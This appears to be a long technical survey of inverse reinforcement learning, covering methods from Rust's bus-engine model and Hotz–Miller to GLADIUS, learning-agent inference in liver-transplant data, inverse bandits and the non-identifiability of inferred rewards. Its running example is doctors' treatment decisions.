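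So the doctors who treated 20% of mild patients may have been choosing at random, or they may have had a good reason each time. If they had reasons, a copy that treats a random 20% matches their choice probabilities but loses the 0.50 that those reasons were worth to them. The equivalence requires the shocks to be independent from one decision to the next, so it doesn't cover a doctor who knows something lasting about a patient that the log omits.

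### Rust's buses and the Hotz–Miller method

John Rust's 1987 study, the best known of this kind, examined a bus company's maintenance manager, who decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine or keep it running. Replacement was expensive, but running costs rose with mileage. Rust used the mileages and decisions to estimate the costs that made the manager's choices most likely. An analyst can use those estimates to predict how often the manager would replace engines if engine prices changed, which a table of past replacement rates cannot show.

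Rust's method, the nested fixed point, has two loops. The outer loop tries different values for the cost parameters, and the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for each set of values. The method uses the data efficiently but becomes impractical when the state has many variables. With ten variables that each take ten values, the inner loop has to cover ten billion states and needs their transition probabilities.

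In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a way to skip the inner loop by reading value differences from the choice probabilities. The calculation is simplest when the analyst knows the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. Take not treating as the anchor, with reward zero. Since π(0 | s) = exp(Q(s, 0) − V(s)) and Q(s, 0) = γE[V(s′) | s, 0],

V(s) = −ln π(0 | s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, 0].

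This is an ordinary linear equation in V, and the unknown rewards have dropped out. For the monthly patients with γ = 0.9 and the observed treatment rates of 20% and 80%, it becomes

V(mild) = 0.22 + 0.9[0.7V(mild) + 0.3V(severe)],

V(severe) = 1.61 + 0.9[0.2V(mild) + 0.8V(severe)].

The solution is V(mild) = 9.0 and V(severe) = 11.6. Adding ln π(1 | s) to V(s) gives Q(s, 1). Subtracting the discounted expected value of the next month then leaves the reward of treating, which is −1.61 for mild cases and +2.07 for severe ones. These rewards are larger in magnitude than the one-step rewards of −1.39 and +1.39 because the calculation now accounts for how each action affects the next state.

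But these values imply, oddly, that the doctors would rather see a severe patient than a mild one. The anchor causes this, because setting the reward for not treating to zero in both states makes an untreated month of severe illness no worse than an untreated month of mild illness. If the analyst sets the reward for an untreated severe month to −2 instead, a mild patient becomes worth more than a severe one, and the gain from treating a severe patient rather than not treating falls from 2.07 to 1.09. Both versions reproduce the doctors' choices exactly. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't restrict the behaviour the model can fit, but interpreting the reward requires a good reason for the anchor's value, such as the price of an engine when the decision is whether to replace one.

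### Estimating rewards from a log alone

Recent estimators are designed to handle large state spaces using only a log of states, actions and next states. The table compares their requirements with those of the older methods, based on comparisons by Kang and by Kang and colleagues.

| Method | Separate model of the dynamics | Other requirement | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point (1987) | Needed | A reward formula with few parameters | Solves a planning problem for every candidate reward |
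| Hotz–Miller (1993) | Needed | Known reward for an anchor action | Errors in the dynamics model accumulate |
| Temporal-difference methods (2019) | Not needed | Known reward for an anchor action | Estimates can diverge |
| IQ-Learn (2021) | Not needed | A penalty on the size of rewards | The penalty decides which reward comes out |
| Offline maximum likelihood (2023) | Needed | A penalty for states the log barely covers | Global guarantee only for linear rewards |
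| GLADIUS (2025) | Not needed | Known reward for an anchor action | Guarantee needs well-behaved function classes |

Adusumilli and Eckardt's temporal-difference methods replace the expected next value with the value of the next state in the log. The log follows the agent's policy, but the Hotz–Miller equation follows a path on which the agent always takes the anchor action. This mismatch can make the linear version unstable. Kang gives a two-state example in which every true value is zero but the estimates grow without limit.

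IQ-Learn fits Q directly and then defines the reward as Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′) | s, a], so the soft Bellman equation holds automatically. Kang shows that, with unlimited data, IQ-Learn's objective apart from the penalty is the log-likelihood of the agent's actions, which is also the objective of behaviour cloning. The data therefore determine the policy, and the penalty selects one of the many rewards consistent with that policy.

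Zeng and colleagues' offline maximum-likelihood method first fits a model of the dynamics to the log. It then alternates between finding the best policy for the current reward and adjusting the reward to make the logged actions more likely. Kang describes it as close to Hotz–Miller, with the useful addition of a penalty that discourages high values in states where the log has little data.

GLADIUS, the algorithm of Kang and colleagues, combines two losses. The log loss of the agent's actions fixes the differences in Q between actions in the same state, and the squared error in the Bellman equation for the anchor action fixes the overall level of Q in each state. Minimising the first loss alone would be imitation, which Kang and colleagues conclude is strictly easier than estimating a reward.

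The squared error needs a correction because the Bellman equation uses the average value of the next state, while each log entry contains only one next state. Suppose the next state's value is 0 or 10 with equal chance and γ = 0.9. Even if Q is exactly right, each entry misses its target by 4.5, for a squared error of 20.25. More data doesn't reduce this error, and an algorithm that minimises it would distort Q to make the values of the next states more similar. GLADIUS trains a second function, ζ(s, a), to predict the value of the next state, and subtracts the part of the error that comes from chance. The reward is then Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a), which requires no separate model of the dynamics.

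Kang and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records. The proof assumes that the chosen function class contains the true Q and that small changes in the parameters can adjust the predictions at every data point independently. Very wide neural networks can meet the second condition, but only while training keeps their parameters close to their initial values. In simulations of the bus problem, including a version with a very large state space, the method matched or outperformed existing ones. Simulations suit this test because the researchers know the true reward, which they never do for a real agent.

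*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) trained a tutoring policy on a small set of student decisions and tested it in a classroom. The policy let students decide how to work on each problem and intervened only when its choice differed from theirs. These students scored higher on the final test than students who received no adaptive guidance. After adjustment for earlier scores, they also did better than students whose tutor had learned by offline reinforcement learning from a much larger log. These results show that the policy was useful, but not that it captured the students' aims. In Islam's related work on logged decisions, grouping students by their apparent rewards predicted their choices better than assuming that they all wanted the same thing, which suggests that a single reward is often too simple.

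### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models also learn rewards from people, but usually from different data. They show a person two answers to the same prompt and record which one the person prefers. A reward model then assigns each answer a score, and the usual formula for the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

This is the softmax rule for two options. If 80% of people prefer A, its score is 1.39 higher than B's, a difference equal to the reward for treating a severe patient. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

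The formula is the same, but the input is a set of comparisons between answers rather than a log of decisions. The patient log records the treatments doctors chose and what happened to their patients, whereas the person comparing two answers wrote neither and may not have been able to. That person also judges complete answers, so the developer doesn't have to separate immediate rewards from later effects. The hospital equivalent would be to show doctors pairs of completed patient histories and ask which they prefer.

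*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* treats inferring a reward from a dataset of behaviour and inferring one from preferences as separate problems. Preference comparisons let a developer ask about situations that no demonstrator encountered. Gleave and Toyer point out that such queries can avoid the ambiguity of rewards inferred from demonstrations but require more work from the people answering them. An analyst with a finished log cannot ask new questions and has to infer the reward from the choices the agent faced.

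## The case for tracking an agent that is still learning

Cloning a policy and inferring a reward both assume that one fixed policy produced the log. This assumption suits an agent who had finished learning before the log began. But doctors who start using a new drug learn about it from the patients in the log, and may treat the last of those patients quite differently from the first.

Suppose we split the patient log in time and find these treatment rates:

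| Severity | First 500 patients | Last 500 patients | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 75 of 250 treated (30%) | 25 of 250 treated (10%) | 20% |
| Severe | 175 of 250 treated (70%) | 225 of 250 treated (90%) | 80% |

Each rate moved by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The pooled rates of 20% and 80% don't match the rates in either half. The value of the doctors' policy rose from 0.54 in the first half to 0.58 in the second, so if the hospital cloned the pooled policy, worth 0.56, it would lose half of that improvement.

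Inferring a reward from the pooled log has the same problem. The log-odds of treating a severe patient were 0.85 early on and 2.20 later, and the pooled figure of 1.39 fits neither period. If we estimate a separate reward for each half, the doctors seem to care much more about giving severe patients the drug in the second half. A simpler explanation is that they wanted their patients to recover all along and changed their minds about what the drug does.

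We can quantify that account with the earlier treatment rule, 1 / (1 + exp(−α(τ − β))), where τ is now the effect the doctors perceived. With α fixed at 6.93 and β at zero, the perceived effect in severe cases rose from +0.12 to +0.32, close to the true +0.30. In mild cases it fell from −0.12 to −0.32, overshooting the true −0.10. But the same four treatment rates also fit doctors who knew the true effects from the start and always had a threshold β of 0.10. In that case α rose from 4.2 to 11.0, meaning that the doctors learned nothing about the drug and only became more consistent. We can therefore tell from the log that the doctors' behaviour changed, but we need further assumptions to conclude that their beliefs changed.

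### How finely to split a log

In practice, the analyst has to choose where to cut the log. Long pieces mix different policies, while short ones contain too little data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) analyses this trade-off for an agent that practises a task over many episodes. Its method, bundle behaviour cloning, groups B successive episodes into a bundle and clones one policy per bundle.

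Let T be the number of steps per episode, γ the discount factor, and ε the most by which the action probabilities can change from one episode to the next. The expected squared error of the clone, as an estimate of the policy at the start of the bundle, is then at most

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)².

The middle term is sampling error, which shrinks as the bundle grows, while the other two measure how far the policy drifts within the bundle. With γ = 0.9, T = 1,000, ε = 0.0001 and ln(|Π|/δ) = 20, the bound is 0.030 for bundles of five episodes and 0.072 for bundles of twenty, compared with the standard bound of 0.040 for cloning a single episode. Pooling therefore helps only when the bundles are small. The proof treats the policies within a bundle as independent, which is not strictly true of a learner's successive policies.

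Sivakumar and colleagues then infer the reward from the differences between successive clones. They assume that the agent learns by REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that changes the policy's parameters θ after each action by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αγᵗ R(sₜ₊₁) ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ),

where α here is the learning rate. If an action becomes more likely after the agent takes it, the reward that followed was positive, and a larger change means a larger reward. This uses information that a settled policy cannot provide. However, the analyst has to know both the update rule and the learning rate, which is plausible for software but not for a doctor.

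### Fitting a rule for learning

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long fitted learning rules to the choices that people and animals make in experiments with rewards. In a typical model, the agent keeps an estimate Q of what each action pays. After taking action a and receiving reward r, it updates the estimate:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + η(r − Q(a)).

With a learning rate η of 0.2 and an initial estimate of 0.50, one success raises the estimate to 0.60 and one failure lowers it to 0.40. A softmax rule turns the estimates into choice probabilities. To fit the model, the researcher replays the record with different values of η and softmax sharpness, and keeps the pair that makes the actual choices most likely.

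Two numbers then summarise how someone learns, if the learning rule has the right form. It may not, because people often give too much weight to recent events or to very bad ones. Inverse online learning, the method of Chan and colleagues, also estimates the form of the rule from the log.

The method rests on three assumptions:

- Mutual observability: the contexts in the log contain everything the agent knew when it acted, and nothing else.
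- Perceived optimality: the agent takes the action it believes will turn out best. If it randomises, it is more likely to treat when it perceives a larger benefit.
- Continual adaptation: the policy may change with experience. This allows for an agent who never changes.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a log cannot confirm mutual observability or perceived optimality. A later section covers what happens when the agent knew more than the log contains. Chan and colleagues defend perceived optimality by arguing that a doctor who violated it would be choosing the worse treatment on purpose. But a doctor might also violate it by trying a drug partly to find out how well it works, or by avoiding one because of side effects that the outcome column does not measure. They do exclude agents who routinely give up good outcomes for information, which they consider a mild restriction in medicine.

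Their model of each decision has three parts.

1. Memory. A list of numbers, Mₜ, summarises the agent's experience so far. A neural network takes the previous memory and the previous log entry (context, action and outcome) and returns the mean and covariance of a normal distribution for the new memory.
2. Perceived effect. A second network converts the memory into a weight for each feature of the context. The perceived effect of treatment, τ̃ₜ, is the weighted sum of the current patient's features.
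3. Choice. The agent treats with a probability that rises smoothly with τ̃ₜ, by the same rule with parameters α and β as in the patient log.

The memory network doesn't take the current patient as input, so it has to encode a general view of the treatment rather than one tailored to that case. The agent's belief updates don't have to follow Bayes' rule, so the network can represent a doctor who overreacts to a recent death. Chan and colleagues deliberately chose a simple weighted sum because they doubt that doctors consider higher-order terms when they assess a patient. They also note that clinical guidelines are often linear cutoffs. The weights can still change after every case, so the policy as a whole can be complicated.

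The softened choice rule replaces a hard rule, under which the agent treats whenever τ̃ₜ is positive. The hard rule would give probability zero to any decision that contradicts it, and it has no useful gradient for training a network.

Perceived effects, like inferred rewards, have an arbitrary zero and scale. Chan and colleagues fix the weights for not treating at zero, so a rise in a treatment's perceived effect could mean that doctors came to think better of the treatment or worse of withholding it. The size of a perceived effect also can't be converted into months of survival. The relative weights of different features are easier to interpret.

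Fitting the model by ordinary maximum likelihood would mean averaging over every possible sequence of memories, which is intractable. Chan and colleagues use variational inference instead. They train an additional network, q, to propose plausible memories given the log, and maximise

E_q[Σₜ ln π(aₜ | τ̃ₜ)] − Σₜ E_q[KL(q(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, log) ‖ p(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, past))],

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first sum is large when the proposed memories explain the agent's actions. The second penalises memories that the memory network would not have produced from past experience. The network q reads the log backwards from the end, so a run of refusals in June can be evidence about what a doctor had come to believe in May. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the actions, and raising it trains all the networks together.

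### The study of liver offers

Chan and colleagues applied the method to decisions about donor livers in the United States. When a liver becomes available for a patient, the clinician considers the condition of the organ and the patient, along with other information such as how often other centres have refused the organ. The clinician then accepts or rejects the offer, and the outcome is how long the patient survives. The data do not identify individual clinicians, so the "agent" is a transplant centre.

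The model's memory receives a patient's survival time at once, but a real centre does not learn it before its next decision. Chan and colleagues reply that the most informative outcome is usually a death soon after the decision. This only reduces the problem, because the centre gets no comparable early signal from a patient who survives for years.

Chan and colleagues first looked at how the weights changed at two-year intervals. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score, which combines laboratory results into one measure of how sick a patient is, had the largest weight of any feature in decisions to accept an offer when it came into use in 2002. Its weight fell over the following years and the policy stabilised. They link this fall to clinicians' growing reluctance to rely on a single score, and to some clinicians' practice of refusing offers for very sick patients in the hope of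 a better match.

They also measured how far the boundary between accepting and rejecting moved after a single outcome. After a centre rejected an offer, the boundary moved further towards acceptance if the patient did badly than if the patient did well. We would expect this if centres learn from their regrets, and a method that assumes a fixed policy could not have detected it.

Finally, they compared how well different methods predicted decisions held out from training. The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen accepted offer a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Average precision is a related measure that gives more weight to the offers a method ranks highest.

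| Method | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, linear | 0.798 ± 0.002 | 0.647 ± 0.001 |
| Behaviour cloning, deep network | 0.803 ± 0.002 | 0.655 ± 0.001 |
| Cloning with a penalty on the implied reward | 0.797 ± 0.008 | 0.662 ± 0.003 |
| Counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning, adapted | 0.553 ± 0.008 | 0.510 ± 0.002 |
| Inverse online learning | 0.824 ± 0.006 | 0.677 ± 0.011 |

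Inverse online learning ranks 824 of every 1,000 such pairs correctly, 21 more than deep cloning. The gain is modest but well outside the reported uncertainty, and the method achieves it with a linear rule at each step. Its lead in average precision is less certain, because its 0.015 gap over the next best method is not much larger than the uncertainty of 0.011.

The gain is good evidence that the history before a decision helps to predict it, but much weaker evidence about beliefs. The cloning methods fitted a single policy to all years, so any method that followed changes in practice would have had an advantage, even if those changes came from new guidelines, new staff or a different mix of patients. A tougher comparison would give a deep network the date and the last few decisions as inputs, without modelling perceived effects. Another useful test would be to shuffle the recorded outcomes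 before training. If the predictions were just as good afterwards, the centres' apparent reactions to success and failure could not explain the gain.

The score of 0.553 also has several possible explanations. The adapted counterfactual method estimates the true effect of accepting an offer and predicts that the centre will act on that estimate. It may have performed near randomly because centres' beliefs about the effect were wrong, because the estimates were wrong, or because clinicians cared about more than survival time. Chan and colleagues attribute the result to unrealistic causal assumptions. They also describe their own model as giving one plausible explanation of behaviour, which may not match how anyone reasoned, and warn that it can overfit when data are scarce.

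### When the rewards are hidden and the agent explores

The inverse contextual bandits of Hüyük and colleagues start with a less informative log, which has contexts and actions but no outcomes, because the rewards that matter are the agent's private assessments of how things went. The agent may also explore. Before each decision, it draws a set of reward weights ρₜ at random from its current beliefs and then acts almost optimally for those weights. An agent who is unsure whether age matters will sometimes act as if it does and sometimes as if it doesn't, so an unusual choice can reflect uncertainty instead of a change of mind.

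The target is the whole sequence of beliefs, together with the true reward weights if possible. This may seem hopeless without the rewards, but a Bayesian learner's beliefs follow a strict pattern. Suppose the beliefs are normal with mean μₜ and covariance Σₜ, and the reward for choosing an option with features x is a weighted sum of those features plus noise of variance σ². After a reward r, the agent's new beliefs are

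Σₜ₊₁ = (Σₜ⁻¹ + xxᵀ/σ²)⁻¹ and μₜ₊₁ = Σₜ₊₁(Σₜ⁻¹μₜ + rx/σ²).

The means depend on the hidden rewards r, but the covariance doesn't, so an analyst who knows the agent's initial uncertainty can calculate from the log how certain the agent was at each step.

Hüyük and colleagues' Bayesian algorithm starts with guesses for the agent's initial beliefs and the true weights. It then samples sequences of hidden rewards that would lead such an agent to take the logged actions, adjusts the guesses to make those sequences more probable, and repeats. A second, nonparametric algorithm does not use Bayes' rule and assumes only that beliefs change over time, with large changes less likely than small ones. It works for more kinds of learner but does not estimate the true weights.

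Hüyük and colleagues used the nonparametric algorithm to study which patients received donor livers in the United States between 1995 and 2020. In 2000, two blood measurements, creatinine and INR (a measure of clotting), were the least important of eight features. Both gained importance over the following years, lost some towards the end of the decade, and gained again from 2015. These changes coincide with events the algorithm had no information about. The MELD score, which gives the most weight to creatinine and INR, was introduced in 2002. Exceptions to the score then became more common until they were capped in 2015. Bilirubin, another part of the score, gained importance only from 2008, which the researchers present as a puzzle for clinicians to investigate.

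The agreement with outside events is better support than a prediction score, because it shows that the inferred weights follow something real. But the events are policy changes, and doctors who start to favour patients with a high INR because of new guidance are complying with it. Their beliefs about who benefits from a transplant may not have changed. The two liver studies also concern different decisions. Chan and colleagues study whether a centre accepts an organ for a given patient, while Hüyük and colleagues study which patient on the waiting list receives it. So the score's early decline in one study doesn't contradict the early rise of its components in the other.

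To check accuracy, Hüyük and colleagues had simulated agents with known beliefs choose between real pairs of organs and patients. The table gives the average error in the inferred beliefs for four of their seven agents. The sampling agent explores as described above, and the greedy agent never explores. The stepping agent learns the correct weights all at once, while the regressing agent learns them gradually and then partly forgets them.

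| Method | Sampling | Greedy | Stepping | Regressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all features | 0.395 | 0.385 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| One fixed reward for the whole log | 0.206 | 0.248 | 0.262 | 0.154 |
| A separate reward for each fifth of the log | 0.369 | 0.310 | 0.333 | 0.292 |
| Inverse contextual bandits, Bayesian | 0.140 | 0.120 | 0.234 | 0.147 |
| Inverse contextual bandits, nonparametric | 0.178 | 0.149 | 0.150 | 0.140 |

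Cutting the log into five independent pieces made the estimates worse for every agent, even though the agents in the table did change. Each piece had too little data, and nothing learned from one piece carried over to the next. Both of Hüyük and colleagues' algorithms avoid this by linking neighbouring beliefs. Their advantage over a single fixed reward is large for the stepping agent, at least with the nonparametric version, but only about 0.01 for the regressing agent. Some comparisons are also noisy. The fixed-reward method's error for the greedy agent has a standard error of 0.20 over five runs.

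The Bayesian algorithm also estimated the true weights more accurately than its competitors. For the sampling agent, its error was 0.149, compared with 0.224 for the fixed-reward method. For the regressing agent, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.246 and 0.251, presumably because the beliefs of an agent who forgets do not settle on the truth. A method that assumes later decisions earn more reward than earlier ones did far worse, with errors above 1.4. That assumption can fail in a bandit problem because later patients may be sicker, even if the doctors have learned a lot.

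### What a learner's choices reveal about true payoffs

A bandit problem without contexts is the easiest setting in which to study whether an observer can infer true rewards by watching a learner. The learner repeatedly chooses among K actions, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. The observer sees which arms the learner chooses but not the rewards it receives. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, call the task of estimating the average rewards from these choices the inverse bandit problem.

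An expert who always pulls the best arm gives no clue about how bad the others are. A learner might, because it gives up on a terrible arm quickly and on a slightly inferior one slowly. Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can help. If the learner pulls arm i an average of n times, then for any estimator there is a problem in which its expected error for that arm's payoff is at least

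(1/16) · min(1/√n, 1).

The reason is that even the learner, who sees the payoffs, can't estimate an arm's average payoff from n pulls with an error much smaller than 1/√n, and the observer can't know more about the arm than the learner found out.

This limit is severe when the learner is good. The observer benefits from the rounds in which the learner loses reward by pulling an inferior arm, and the best bandit algorithms pull such an arm a number of times proportional to ln T over T rounds. Going from a million rounds to a trillion only doubles that number, which reduces the observer's smallest achievable error by less than a third.

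Guo and colleagues come close to the limit for two families of algorithms when the observer knows which one the learner uses. Successive elimination pulls all the surviving arms in turn and drops an arm when its average is more than 2√(2 ln T / n) below the best. At that moment, the gap must be close to the threshold. If the learner plans for 10,000 rounds (T) and drops an arm after 200 pulls (n), the observer can infer a gap of about 0.61. If it takes 800 pulls, the inferred gap is about 0.30. A similar estimator works for upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which pull the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. In simulations with two arms, the squared error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the learner's regret.

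They also tried the idea on a search for charging protocols that maximise battery life, using lifetimes based on experiments and physical simulation. The estimates improved as the search continued, even with 20 protocols. Without running new tests, an engineer could therefore learn something about the protocols that the search had abandoned.

The observer needs to know the learner's algorithm. Suppose a learner pulls arms at random for the first T^(2/3) rounds (10,000 out of a million) and then commits to the arm with the best average. Its average regret per round vanishes as T grows, which makes it a "no-regret" learner, but the timing of its pulls carries no information about the payoffs. The observer finds out which arm had the best average, but not by how much. Counting pulls without knowing the algorithm's details also fails in general, because the resulting estimates need not converge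 to the true gaps between the arms' payoffs.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) generalises the negative result, assuming only that the learner has no regret in the long run. A learner that always plays the first action has no regret if that action gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, or if all the actions give the same reward. Its behaviour is identical in both cases, so any estimate of the rewards must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however long the observer watches.

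However, the observer can recover the best action by predicting, in each round, that it is whatever the learner did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), an observer who acts on these predictions has total regret of at most 1 + f(T). With several states, the observer repeats the learner's last action in the current state, and the number of states replaces the 1 in the bound.

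Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer can recover the rewards from a different kind of learner. This learner follows a softmax policy based on its current reward estimates, which converge to the truth. The observer takes logarithms of the action frequencies, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If the learner's total estimation error grows no faster than √T, the observer's total error grows at the same rate up to a logarithmic factor, provided no action becomes too rare. The observer's average error therefore shrinks to zero, once a convention fixes the overall level of the rewards.

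This works because a softmax learner keeps choosing worse actions even after it knows the rewards perfectly, at rates that depend on how much worse they are. Such a learner has regret in the long run, so the two results don't conflict. Which result applies to doctors depends on whether the rates of their rarer choices also reflect how much worse those choices are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues themselves doubt that the softmax model captures the limits of human reasoning.

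### Recovering what the learner believed

Guo and colleagues leave learners who randomise as an open problem, and note that people are known to do so. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) study such learners in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*. They estimate what the learner believed the payoff gaps between arms were at each step, correct or not, rather than the true payoffs.

Suppose the learner has normal beliefs about each arm, with mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ. Petriconi and colleagues' reference learner pulls arm a with probability

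qₐ = v((μₐ − κ)/σₐ),

where v is an increasing function from 0 to 1, such as the normal distribution function, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. This closely resembles Thompson sampling, a popular method that pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best. Unlike Thompson sampling, it is easy to invert. Applying the inverse of v to both sides gives μₐ = σₐv⁻¹(qₐ) + κ. The gap between the most-pulled arm, b, and arm a is therefore

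μ_b − μₐ = σ_b v⁻¹(q_b) − σₐ v⁻¹(qₐ),

and the unknown κ has cancelled.

In Hüyük and colleagues' model, the observer can work out the standard deviations without seeing any rewards, because they depend only on the prior, the noise and the number of pulls. For two arms with a prior variance and noise variance of 1, 15 pulls of one and 3 of the other give standard deviations of 1/√16 = 0.25 and 1/√4 = 0.50. If the learner now pulls the arms with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and v is the standard normal distribution function, which equals 0.8 at 0.84 and 0.2 at −0.84, the perceived gap is 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.84 × 0.50 = 0.63.

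The method becomes unreliable as the learner settles on one arm, because very different beliefs about the alternatives then produce nearly the same behaviour. A one-point drop in a probability moves v⁻¹ by 0.04 when it is from 20% to 19%, but by 0.80 when it is from 1.1% to 0.1%. Petriconi and colleagues therefore invert only the rounds in which the learner pulls an arm other than its usual favourite and both arms have a probability of at least γ. At γ = 0.2, the doctors' early treatment rates of 70% and 30% would meet the probability condition, but their later rates of 90% and 10% would not. Raising γ makes each estimate more reliable but reduces the number of rounds that can be estimated.

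The observer also has to estimate the probabilities, and a single pull gives little information about them. If the learner updates its beliefs only after every n pulls, the observer can use the frequencies within each batch. With four arms, 20,000 rounds and batches of 1,000, all the estimated probabilities are within 0.064 of the true values with 95% confidence. Batches of 2,000 reduce the margin to 0.043, but the learner then updates its beliefs half as often. For learners that update after every pull, Petriconi and colleagues tried using the frequencies over the last 20, 50 or 100 actions. The errors generally shrank as the learner's behaviour stabilized, but this method has no guarantee of accuracy.

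Their main simulations used four arms with average payoffs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The method recovered the reference learner's gaps almost perfectly from the exact probabilities, and when it was given frequencies from batches instead, it did better with larger batches. They then applied it to three learners that follow other rules, using exact probabilities, 2,000 rounds and γ = 0.4. The errors were smallest for Thompson sampling, which uses the same beliefs as the reference learner and similar probabilities, and largest for Maillard sampling, which forms its estimates differently.

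In all these runs, the number of usable rounds levelled off as the learners concentrated on one arm. Petriconi and colleagues' overall measure averages the error over every round and counts the error in unusable rounds as zero, so it keeps falling even when the estimates are no longer improving. With eight arms, hardly any rounds were usable at γ = 0.4, because two arms together had to account for at least 80% of the probability. The overall error was therefore tiny, and Petriconi and colleagues caution against reading it as success.

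The observer must also know how uncertain the learner was at the start. When Petriconi and colleagues gave the observer a prior variance for one arm that was between a quarter and four times the correct value, the largest errors came early in the run. The errors generally shrank as the learner made more pulls and the prior mattered less. A real doctor's early decisions would be the most informative about how strongly the doctor held their beliefs, but inferences from those decisions would also be the most sensitive to a wrong guess about what the doctor thought before the log began.

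## Whether an inferred reward says more than a copied policy

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning for two purposes and don't always distinguish them. Abbeel and Ng wanted a policy that performs as well as the expert's, and the reward weights were only a means of finding it. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want the expert's objective itself, because it could predict how the expert would act in situations nobody has observed. This second purpose is more ambitious and requires the expert's behaviour to determine the reward, but more than one reward generally fits the same behaviour, even with unlimited data.

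### A perfect fit from the copied policy

In the maximum-entropy model, the agent picks actions with probability π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′) | s, a] and V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a). Suppose an analyst clones the policy and uses its logarithm as the reward, r(s, a) = ln π(a | s). If V is zero everywhere, then Q equals ln π, and V(s) = ln Σₐ π(a | s) = ln 1 = 0, so the equations hold. This reward reproduces the observed policy exactly, and the analyst needs only the cloned policy to compute it.

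Many other rewards fit equally well. Take any function c of the state and let

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γE[c(s′) | s, a].

Q and V both rise by c(s), so their difference and the policy it determines stay the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied this change in 1999. Researchers call it potential shaping, and c is the potential. Over an episode, the agent collects an extra c(s₀) − γc(s₁), then γ(c(s₁) − γc(s₂)), and so on. Everything cancels except c(s₀), which the agent's choices cannot affect.

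No other rewards are compatible with the policy. If some reward r with value V reproduces it, then ln π = Q − V, which rearranges to

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a].

This is the log-policy reward shaped by V, so one number per state remains free however many decisions are logged. Kang credits the result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for the economists' model in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gave the version for entropy-regularised agents in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

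The example of monthly patients from the earlier section on rewards, with γ still at 0.9, shows how much this freedom matters. The shaped reward in the table uses c = 10 for mild cases and c = 0 for severe ones. The anchored reward comes from the Hotz–Miller calculation, which sets the reward for not treating to zero.

| State and action | Chance of a mild case next month | Log-policy reward | Shaped reward | Anchored reward |
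|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, untreated | 70% | −0.22 | 3.48 | 0 |
| Mild, treated | 60% | −1.61 | 2.99 | −1.61 |
| Severe, untreated | 20% | −1.61 | −3.41 | 0 |
| Severe, treated | 50% | −0.22 | −4.72 | 2.07 |

All three rewards give treatment rates of exactly 20% and 80%, but they imply different motives for the doctors. Under the log-policy reward, treating a severe patient is worth 1.39 more than not treating, and the future makes no difference. Under the shaped reward, treating a severe patient gives an immediate reward 1.31 lower than not treating, perhaps because of side effects. The doctors treat anyway because treatment raises the chance of a mild case next month by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.70. The net gain is again 1.39.

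Suppose doctors with the same aims work in a second hospital, where the drug does not change a severe patient's chances for next month. Only the immediate reward then affects whether they treat severe patients. The log-policy reward predicts that they will still treat 80% of these patients, the shaped reward predicts 21%, and the anchored reward predicts 89%.

The log-policy reward predicts no change because it was derived without using the dynamics or the discount factor. It gives V = 0 and the same policy in every environment, so planning with it in the second hospital reproduces the first hospital's policy.

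### Assumptions that fix the reward

Magnac and Thesmar solve this with the anchor action from the Hotz–Miller method, a reference action whose reward the analyst knows in each state. This action can differ from state to state.

This normalisation never affects how well the model fits, so an error in it cannot be detected from the log. Changing the reward for an untreated severe month from 0 to −2, as in the earlier example, lowers the predicted treatment rate in the second hospital from 89% to 75%.

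*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* widens the choice of normalisation. The analyst picks weights μ(a | s) that add up to one in each state and requires

Σₐ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s)

for a chosen function g. Putting all the weight on one action gives the reference-action rule. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state sum to zero. Another option is to use the observed policy as the weights and estimate g from a separate dataset of states and outcomes. This has the best claim to be more than a convention, because g then comes from evidence, provided the outcomes measure what the agent cared about.

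Another option is to pick the smallest compatible reward. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) minimise the mean squared reward over the situations the expert visits, which gives a unique answer. They call this reward a canonical representative and don't claim it is the expert's true reward. In their analysis, selecting it barely amplifies errors in the cloned policy if the analyst knows the dynamics.

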